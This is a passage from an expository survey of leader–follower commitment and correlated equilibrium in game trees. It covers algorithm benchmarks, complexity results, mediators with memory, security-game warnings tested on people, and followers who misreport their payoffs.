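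Čermák and colleagues compared the methods on randomly generated games with up to five moves per player, at most three or four options per move, and partly opposed interests. In games where the follower had about a million plans, the older method typically took around ten minutes, while the new ones often took less than a second. The table shows how many of 844 games of roughly that size each method solved in each time range.

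| Method | Up to 1 s | 1–5 s | 5–30 s | 30 s–2 min | 2–25 min | 25 min–4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older program | 2 | 12 | 137 | 245 | 393 | 55 |
| Separate programs | 583 | 191 | 54 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Switches at one set | 483 | 279 | 72 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches at all sets | 529 | 259 | 51 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The variant with separate programs solved the most games within a second but had the worst average of the three, because a few games needed very many programs. Its slowest run took 773 seconds, compared with 57 seconds with switches at all sets and two and a half hours for the older program.

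Čermák and colleagues think that separate programs do best when only a few information sets have inconsistent advice and when recommendations barely improve on ordinary commitment. If so, the quick runs are indirect evidence that recommendations add little in many random games. Čermák and colleagues timed the methods but did not report how much recommendations raised the leader's payoff.

The speed-up was much smaller in the search game (times in seconds):

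| Moves | Older program | Separate programs | Switches at one set | Switches at all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 863 | 212 | 272 | 257 |
| 6 | 42,261 | 10,790 | 11,263 | 11,997 |

With six moves, the older program took almost twelve hours and the new ones took three hours or a little more. The older program needs relatively few switches because the intruder has few options compared with the joint options of two patrols. Its size also grows only in proportion to the game's size, while the correlation plan grows with the square of the game's size. The gain of several orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract holds for the random games but not for this one, which looks more like the security problems that motivate the research.

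Two papers from 2018 extended the approach. Černý and colleagues generated strategies incrementally, hoping to repeat the large speed-ups such methods had brought in one-shot games. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* ran a similar search on a slightly perturbed version of the program for recommendation plans, to find commitments that satisfy a stricter definition of equilibrium.

### Chance moves

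In games with chance moves, tables can look consistent even when no lottery produces them. In the earlier example with red and blue cards, no lottery could make the players always match when at least one card was red and always differ when both were blue. Suppose one player is the leader and both get 1 when their moves fit this pattern and 0 otherwise. The impossible table satisfies the program's constraints, so the program's value is 1. But every draw from a lottery loses on at least one of the four deals, so no recommendation plan can win more than three quarters of the time.

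Finding the best plan is NP-hard once a game has both chance moves and hidden information. Von Stengel and Forges's proof for EFCE uses a game in which both players always receive the same payoff, so it still holds without the leader's obedience conditions. Weakening the follower's conditions does not remove the hardness either. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* proved that finding the optimum is NP-hard even when players only have to accept or reject the whole plan before play. The difficulty comes from describing the possible lotteries rather than from the obedience conditions.

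Čermák and colleagues repaired the program for ordinary commitment only. With chance moves, play can reach several positions in one of the leader's information sets even if the follower always gets the same advice at each decision. They grouped these positions by the chance moves that led to them and required the leader's total probability for each move to be the same in every group, so that she couldn't react to a chance move she hadn't seen. They proved, as before, that a solution with consistent advice is an ordinary commitment and that the program's value is never below that of the best ordinary commitment.

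In the card game, allowing only one answer for the follower's red card lowers the program's value from 1 to 3/4, the value of the best ordinary commitment. The search therefore still reaches the correct result. Without chance moves, its first solution is the leader's best recommendation plan, but with them it may not correspond to any plan she could carry out.

Not all chance moves cause this difficulty. If both players could see both cards, each deal would lead to its own information sets, and the answers for different deals could not conflict. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (2020) proved that the best EFCE can be found in polynomial time when all chance moves are public. Zhang and colleagues gave an exact polynomial-time algorithm for turn-taking stochastic games, in which the players' own moves are also visible and play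 can return to earlier positions.

### Several followers

In a one-shot game, solving one linear program gives the best recommendation plan for any number of followers. In a game tree with hidden moves, the problem becomes NP-hard once there is a second follower, even without chance moves.

An adapted version of the logical puzzle from von Stengel and Forges's proof shows why. The game uses a list of requirements such as "x is true or y is false". The first follower, a saboteur, picks one requirement. The second follower sees it and names one of its variables. The leader hears only the variable's name and answers "true" or "false". She and the second follower each get 1 if the answer satisfies the requirement, and the saboteur gets 1 if it doesn't.

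Suppose a plan always gives the leader 1. The saboteur then always gets 0, and he obeys only if no other requirement would ever give him more. So on every draw, the names and answers must satisfy every requirement on the list, including those he was not told to pick. That is possible only if a single assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. If such an assignment exists, the leader can use it for her answers and tell the second follower which variable to name. Deciding whether she can get 1 is therefore as hard as deciding whether the list has a solution.

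In the original proof, chance picked the requirement. The leader could not pick it herself, because the lottery would then draw the requirement together with answers that suit it. The saboteur prevents this because he is free to pick something else.

For EFCE the boundary lies in the same place, between two-player games without chance moves and games with more players or chance moves. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* showed that even with many players and chance moves, some optimal EFCE has a short description, so the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Čermák and colleagues left open, among other questions, whether their search extends to several followers.

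If players hear their whole plan before play, an optimal equilibrium may have no short description. The PSPACE-hardness proof for that case, mentioned earlier, uses a game in which every optimal equilibrium is a lottery over exponentially many combinations of strategies. The proof needs chance moves, and a claim that it also works without them has been withdrawn.

Finding any such equilibrium, good or bad, is a separate problem that had been open since at least 2008. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, placed it in PPAD, a class that also contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player payoff table. They derived the result interactively with the AI model GPT Astra 6.2. Their algorithm returns a lottery whose number of strategy combinations is at most quadratic in the size of the game. They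 also proved that finding an equilibrium this compact is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. A fast method for finding one would also give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. A fast method that returns larger lotteries remains possible.

### Mediators who remember

The players can win the card game on every deal if they can report their cards to whoever gives the advice. For example, the first player reports a card, hears "0" and plays it. The second player then reports a card and hears "1" if both cards are blue and "0" otherwise. Sealed envelopes can't achieve this, because the advice for a blue card in the second player's envelope can't depend on the first player's card.

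In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2022) built a general theory around this difference. Their mediator receives a message from each player who is about to move, replies with a recommendation and remembers everything. If players can send any message, including a false one, the result is a communication equilibrium, which Forges and Myerson introduced in 1986. If players can keep silent but can't lie, Zhang and Sandholm call it a full-certification equilibrium. They proved that a computer can find the best equilibrium of either kind in polynomial time, with any number of players and any chance moves.

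In their proof, Zhang and Sandholm add the mediator to the game tree as an extra player, a leader who commits to a way of replying to messages. She chooses the commitment that is best for her among those that make honesty and obedience a best response for everyone else. To keep the larger tree manageable, she treats any message she can tell is false as silence, and the tree leaves out cases where two players deviate, since an equilibrium only has to withstand one deviator at a time. The tree's size is then at most proportional to the number of positions times the number of courses of action. If players can't lie, its size is almost proportional to that of the original tree.

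When the mediator has perfect recall, a modest number of linear constraints describes all her strategies, and linear programming finds the best one. In EFCE, players can't lie and the mediator remembers only her conversation with the player she is currently advising, so her strategies no longer have this short linear description. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that, within their family of equilibria, the problem is hard because the mediator forgets.

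A leader with moves of her own can use the same method. The mediator maximises the leader's payoff, and the player who carries out the leader's moves gets a constant payoff and so never gains by disobeying. In games with chance and hidden moves, a leader can therefore efficiently compute her best plan if her followers report to her during play and she remembers what they report. This doesn't solve the original problem, because her plan may now depend on information that could not affect recommendations sealed in an envelope in advance.

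The assumption about lying can matter more than the assumption about memory. Zhang and Sandholm computed the highest total payoff for several games, including small versions of the Sheriff game described earlier and a ridesharing game in which chance moves are hidden from some players:

| Game | EFCE | Memory, no lying | Memory, lying possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, 396 leaves | 9.08 | 10.00 | 0.82 |
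| Ridesharing, 4,356 leaves | 9.37 | 9.62 | 9.59 |

In the ridesharing game, the mediator's memory helped whether or not players could lie, because the mediator could pass information from one player to the other. When they couldn't lie, it also saved computing time. The full-certification equilibrium took 0.16 seconds to compute, compared with twelve and a half minutes for the best EFCE. With lying allowed, computing the equilibrium took just over three minutes, and the computer ran out of memory on larger games.

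When the mediator in the Sheriff games had to rely on the players' word, every communication equilibrium gave the players the same payoffs, the worst that any EFCE allows. Allowing her to pay players raised the total payoff in the small Sheriff game from 0.82 to 42, after subtracting the payments, but in that case, before paying, she learned whether a player had been honest.

Zhang and Sandholm argue that many proposed uses of correlated equilibrium should switch to communication or certification equilibria, because a rational mediator with a memory would use that memory. The argument is strong for a ridesharing platform, which can check where its drivers are. In the Sheriff figures, where nobody can check what players report, an EFCE earns more only because it never relies on those reports.

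## 2015 onwards: followers who doubt, err or lie

A recommendation plan works only if the follower believes the odds the leader states, responds to them without error, and has told her the truth about his payoffs. Much of the evidence on how people respond comes from warnings, which advise an attacker to give up.

### Warnings in security games

In a security game, a defender (the leader) spreads a few guards at random over many targets. An attacker (the follower) knows the odds and picks a target. In 2015, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues added a second stage in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*. After picking a target, the attacker receives a signal about it, and the defender has committed in advance to the odds of each signal. The attacker then attacks or withdraws, and withdrawing gives both players 0. As with a mediator's advice, one signal for each of the attacker's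 actions is enough.

In their example, a defender has nine air marshals for 20 flights, so each flight has a marshal with probability 0.45. An attack on a flight without a marshal gives the attacker 1 and the defender −2. An attack on a flight with a marshal gives him −1 and her 1. Without warnings, the attacker expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so he attacks, and the defender expects 0.45 − 2 · 0.55 = −0.65. A tenth marshal would have deterred him.

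Now suppose that the captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one, and on nine in eleven of those that don't:

| | Announcement | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Marshal on board** | 0.45 | 0 |
| **No marshal** | 0.45 | 0.10 |

After an announcement, the chance of a marshal is one half. Attacking is then worth 0 to the attacker, and he breaks the tie in the defender's favour by withdrawing. If she stays silent, he attacks and she loses 2, so her average payoff is −0.2. If the numbers of flights and marshals grow but she stays one marshal short of half the number of flights, her payoff approaches −0.5 without warnings and 0 with them.

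In a one-shot game, the defender could do as well by openly adopting the odds that the attacker infers from an announcement. Here she would need marshals on half of the 20 flights, and she has one too few. The warning helps because the attacker chooses his flight before hearing it. On average, two flights have no warning, and he would board one of them if he could hear every announcement first. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker watches several targets before choosing.

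The warnings leave the attacker's expected payoff at 0.1, which now comes from a one-in-ten chance of a safe attack. Xu and colleagues prove that the best scheme never changes his expected payoff on the chosen target.

Let g be the defender's gain from catching an attacker, l her loss from a successful attack, r the attacker's reward for success and c his penalty for being caught. If he would attack without a signal, warnings help her exactly when l · c is greater than g · r. In a zero-sum game the two products are equal, so warnings don't help her.

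If he would stay away without a signal and g · r is the greater product, she can gain by luring him in. Suppose a decoy has a guard 60% of the time, with g = 2 and the other three numbers equal to 1. He expects −0.2 from attacking, so he stays away. If she warns him off a third of the times there is a guard, then a guard is present half the times she stays silent. He is then willing to attack when she is silent, and she earns 0.4 · 2 − 0.4 · 1 = 0.4 on average.

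### How people respond to warnings

Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested this scheme on 290 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant played an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers, while two security analysts monitored one computer each. The screen showed each computer's reward, penalty and chance of being monitored. One computer, for example, offered 8 points, carried a penalty of 5, and was monitored 51% of the time. Under the scheme, that computer showed a warning whenever an analyst was watching it, and 65% of the time when none was.

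After choosing a computer and seeing the message, participants decided whether to go through with the attack. They played four rounds of 25 trials and received a dollar plus two cents per point, with a cap on the bonus. The prediction in the table is for perfectly rational players who withdraw whenever they see a warning.

| Group | Participants | Predicted attack rate | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
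| Warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Warnings that state how often they are false | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |

These rates cover all trials, and the scheme shows a warning on about two thirds of them. If participants in the first group almost always attacked when they saw no warning, they must have ignored roughly 70% of the warnings. Telling participants how often the warnings were false made little difference.

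The result damages the theory less than it appears to, because ignoring a warning did not lower participants' average payoff. The scheme adds false warnings until attacking after a warning is worth exactly 0, the same as withdrawing. The experiment therefore tests whether people break ties in the leader's favour at least as much as whether they understand odds.

In theory, the defender can fix this by making slightly fewer warnings false, so that withdrawing is strictly better for the attacker. But a change large enough for people to notice may lower her payoff substantially. In the air marshal example, if the attacker obeys 30% of announcements, the defender gets −0.515. If she drops a third of the false announcements, the attacker loses 0.2 on average by attacking after an announcement, but more flights have no announcement. He would then have to obey 90% of announcements for her to do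 as well as before.

In *Warning Time*, Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues (2019) proposed sending fewer warnings, true and false alike. The share of warnings that are false stays the same, but silence no longer guarantees a safe attack. Against a perfectly rational attacker, this only hurts the defender. In the air marshal example, her gain from announcements is 0.45 times the fraction she keeps, times the fraction that attackers obey. Dropping a quarter of the announcements therefore helps her if obedience rises by more than a third, for instance from 30% to above 40%.

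*Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, by Cooney, Wang and colleagues, tested the idea in the same computer game that year. Across 17,786 warnings from three experiments, the frequency of warnings was the best predictor of whether people obeyed. In the second round, participants ignored 83% of warnings on computers that showed one at least 77% of the time, and 61% on computers that showed one less than 62% of the time. The computers also had different rewards and penalties, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

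Cooney and colleagues then trained a decision tree and a neural network to predict obedience, and used the predictions to set a separate warning rate for each computer. The neural network's scheme kept nearly all the warnings on safer, less tempting computers and about half of those on risky, tempting ones. Both schemes and a uniform 25% cut in warnings gave the defender significantly better results over the four rounds than the original scheme.

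The uniform cut produced some of the highest obedience but did worse than the original scheme in the last round. Participants attacked more than 96% of the time when they saw no warning, so each warning the defender dropped almost certainly led to an attack. Participants also became more obedient with experience. The neural network's scheme took advantage of this by sending fewer warnings in the first three rounds and more in the last.

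An earlier attempt had adjusted only the share of false warnings. It led to more warnings overall, and the defender did worse than under the original scheme. All these results come from online workers playing for small sums, and Cooney and colleagues call for tests with experts and in more realistic settings.

Warnings also reach people who mean no harm. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) studies organisations that audit requests for sensitive data, where a warning may deter an employee with a legitimate request. It accounts for this effect when it computes the best probabilities for warnings and audits, so the best scheme for mostly honest staff may differ from the best one against a known attacker.

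### Doubt about the lottery

Even a follower who understands the odds needs a reason to believe that the leader will keep to them. Once an attacker has boarded a flight without a marshal, an announcement would raise the defender's payoff by 2, so she would like to make one every time. But if she always did, he would learn nothing from the announcements and would attack, and her average payoff would fall back to −0.65.

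Xu and colleagues reply that the defender will keep to the scheme because attackers would otherwise stop trusting the signals. This argument requires the game to be repeated and attackers to have some way of detecting that she has departed from the scheme. A single false announcement doesn't show that she has, since the scheme allows them, and an attacker who withdraws may never learn whether there was a marshal. Observers could count announcements. A defender who follows the scheme makes one on 90% of flights, so observers would need to hear 29 in a row before the probability of such a run under the scheme fell below 5%.

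Counting would not catch a defender who kept to 90% but changed which flights were silent. She could make an announcement on every flight without a marshal and stay silent on some flights with one, to trap attackers. Attackers would discover this trick sooner, because under the honest scheme a silent flight never carries a marshal.

Suppose instead that everyone could check the draw after each flight, and that attackers would ignore all announcements once they had caught her cheating. She would gain 2 at once from a false announcement but lose 0.45 on every later attempt. If each attempt counts γ times as much as the one before, she stays honest when 0.45 · γ/(1 − γ) is at least 2, or γ is at least about 0.82. Repetition can therefore replace commitment when the defender is patient, attempts are frequent and records are open, but it does little for a defender who faces a single attack.

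The leader can sometimes get the full benefit of recommendations even if the follower only partly trusts her to follow her draw. In the example where recommendations raised her payoff from 1 to 1.5, the follower goes on only if he expects her to recommend right at least half the time, and she would rather recommend left. Suppose she follows her draw with probability λ and otherwise recommends left, and her later moves always match the recommendation she sent. If λ is 0.8, she can set the draw to come up right 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. He then still hears "right" half the time, and she still averages 1.5.

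This works until λ falls to 0.5, when she has to draw right every time. Below 0.5, she must also promise him more on the left, and her best payoff is 3λ. At λ = 1/3 this payoff falls to 1, which she could get from an ordinary commitment.

In this game, public randomness can remove the doubt about the odds. Once the follower has gone on, someone tosses a coin in front of both players, and the result determines the recommendation. The leader must still commit to her later moves, but the follower no longer has to trust her to choose the recommendation fairly.

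The announcements on flights must depend on where the marshals are, which has to stay secret, so a public coin can't replace them. The defender could instead seal a secret number in an envelope before a public lottery draws a second number. A published rule would turn the two numbers into marshal placements and announcements, and she would open the envelope after the flights. She could not steer the draw, and anyone could check afterwards whether she had followed it. Because this reveals cheating without preventing it, she must still stand to lose something if she cheats. Geffner's lottery over fines, described earlier, provides a direct penalty for bad advice.

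### Mistakes and costly threats

The leader can threaten the harshest punishment without lowering her payoff if the follower never makes a mistake, but she has to carry it out if he does. In the three-round version of Tantrum with q = 2, her best plan earns her 1.5, but if he refuses by mistake in the first round, she must throw three tantrums and gets −3.

A threat can be worth making even if the follower sometimes errs and the leader has to carry it out. In the background section's example, the leader earns 2 by sending the follower left and threatening to choose (0, 1) on the right, where she would rather choose (1, 3). Suppose he takes the wrong branch with probability e. With the threat, she gets 2(1 − e) on average. Without it, he means to go right, and she gets 1 when he does and 4 when he goes left by mistake, which averages 1 + 3e. The threat is therefore worth making if e is less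 than 1/5.

*Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* provides a general way to allow for rare mistakes. Its definition gives every move a small positive probability and then lets these probabilities shrink towards zero. It places one requirement on each player:

- The follower must play a best reply at every information set, including those that he reaches only through a mistake. He allows for the leader's future mistakes but not his own.
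- The leader's commitment must be the best available from each of her information sets onwards, allowing for the follower's future mistakes. When she considers a change, she assumes that he will adjust his replies to it throughout the game.

Because the follower adjusts his replies, a costly threat can survive if it deters him. Withdrawing it would change what he does on purpose, while carrying it out matters only after a mistake, and mistakes become vanishingly rare. But the leader can no longer threaten more than she needs to. Suppose that going left gives (5, 3), and that on the right she chooses between (2, 4), (1, 1) and (−3, 0). To deter him from going right, she must hold him to 3 there. Her options compare as follows if he slips 1% of the time:

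| Threat on the right | His payoff there | Her payoff, no mistakes | Her payoff, 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (−3, 0) | 0 | 5 | 4.92 |
| Always (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 4.96 |
| (2, 4) two thirds of the time, otherwise (1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4.967 |

All three threats are equally good if nobody makes mistakes, but if mistakes are possible, however rare, the mildest threat that still deters the follower is best. A quasi-perfect equilibrium therefore excludes the other two. The harshest punishment is still useful for calculating what the follower will accept, but the leader should not always adopt it.

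The definition assumes that she is committed to the threat, even if she would rather abandon it once he has slipped. In that respect it is weaker than subgame perfection, which would rule out such a threat.

Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule, but the rule may not be the usual one. Earlier work had shown that as mistakes shrink to zero, a sequence of equilibria with favourable tie-breaking can converge to one without it. The relative rates at which mistakes shrink also matter. Suppose the leader slips into a position where one of her two moves is clearly worse. If a slip has probability ε, and a slip followed by the worse move must have probability at least ε/3, she will choose the worse move a third of the time after a slip, however small ε becomes. The mathematical conditions therefore require the minimum probability of a longer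 sequence of mistakes to shrink faster than that of a shorter one.

Finding such an equilibrium is NP-hard. The minimum probabilities are so small that the paper's search needs arbitrary-precision arithmetic, but it can find approximate solutions in games with thousands of positions.

Such an equilibrium is an ordinary commitment, so its definition does not cover how a leader should design recommendations for a follower who makes mistakes. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) adds mistakes to correlated equilibrium in game trees, but without a leader. It notes that an older refinement for payoff tables, when applied to complete strategies, does not generally prevent players from choosing badly at positions they did not expect to reach.

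### Followers who misstate their payoffs

The leader has to know the follower's payoffs to find her best commitment. If she learns them from what he says or does, he can act as if they were different. Shoppers do something similar when they change credit cards to avoid personalised prices. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, worked out how much a follower can gain by doing this. The journal version appeared in 2025.

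In their model, the follower first reports a payoff for every leaf of a tree with perfect information and no chance moves. The leader believes the report and makes her best commitment. The follower then acts as the reported payoffs imply, but receives his true payoff. In one example, a false report raises his true payoff from 3 to 4.

In the background section's game, a follower can hurt the leader with a simple lie. An honest follower goes left and gets 1, while the leader gets 2. Suppose he claims that going left would give him −1 whatever she does. Then no threat about what she would do on the right could make him go left, so she settles for choosing (1, 3) there, which raises his payoff to 3 and lowers hers to 1.

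Chen and colleagues prove that if the leader can make only pure commitments, the follower can bring about any leaf that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself. He can find the best such leaf in time proportional to the size of the tree. A leader who knows the follower's payoffs has less freedom, because she has to give him at least his punishment value at every decision he makes on the way to the leaf.

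If the leader can randomise, the conditions are more complicated, but the follower's best lie gives him at least as much as it would against pure commitments. His best outcome needs at most two leaves, and an algorithm finds it and a suitable report in time that grows no faster than S · Z² for a tree with S decision positions and Z leaves.

The follower can sometimes gain a lot by exaggerating his conflict with the leader. Suppose that going right gives (1, 1), and that on the left the leader chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 5). If he is honest, she chooses (4, 0) 80% of the time, which gives her 3.2 and him 1. If he instead reports the negatives of her payoffs, which are −4 and 0 on the left and −1 on the right, she believes that he will go left only if she chooses (4, 0) at most 25% of the time. At 25%, she gets 1 and his true payoff is 3.75.

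At these odds, the leader is indifferent between sending the follower left and letting him go right, where he would get only 1. He can avoid this risk by reporting a payoff of −1.04 for going right. Her best commitment is then to choose (4, 0) 26% of the time, which gives her 1.04 and him 3.7. He can get as close as he likes to 3.75 this way, but he can't be sure of reaching it. In other games, a follower who insists on a unique outcome gets far less than one who hopes the leader will choose the equilibrium he prefers. Chen and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for both kinds of follower.

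Their theorems cover pure and randomised commitments without recommendations, but the same kind of lie can defeat a recommendation plan. In the version of the game where the follower can leave for 2, the best plan gives the leader 1.5 and him 2. If he claims that going left would give him −1, she can never get him to obey a recommendation to go left, so she always recommends right, which gives her 1 and him 3. The lie removes her entire gain from recommendations. No lie can push her below her maximin payoff, because she can always commit to the strategy that guarantees it. The theorems don't show which outcomes above that payoff a follower could bring about by lying to a leader who uses recommendations.

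The model assumes that the leader suspects nothing. Chen and colleagues consider this plausible for a platform that deals with a huge number of customers at once, and leave countermeasures to future work. For games with private information, Xu, Freeman and colleagues require that each type of follower does best by listening to the signals meant for it. This removes the reason to lie but may reduce the leader's gains.

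A suspicious leader can also ignore a follower's claim to dislike the left. In the background section's game, suppose that a share h of followers would go left under the original threat, while the rest really would get −1 there. If she keeps the threat, she gets 2 from the first group and 0 from the second, an average of 2h. If she believes everyone who makes the claim, every follower will make it, and she gets 1. Making separate promises to followers who make the claim and those who don't can't raise her payoff above the larger of 2h and 1. She should therefore keep the threat whenever h is more than one half, and lying then gains the follower nothing.
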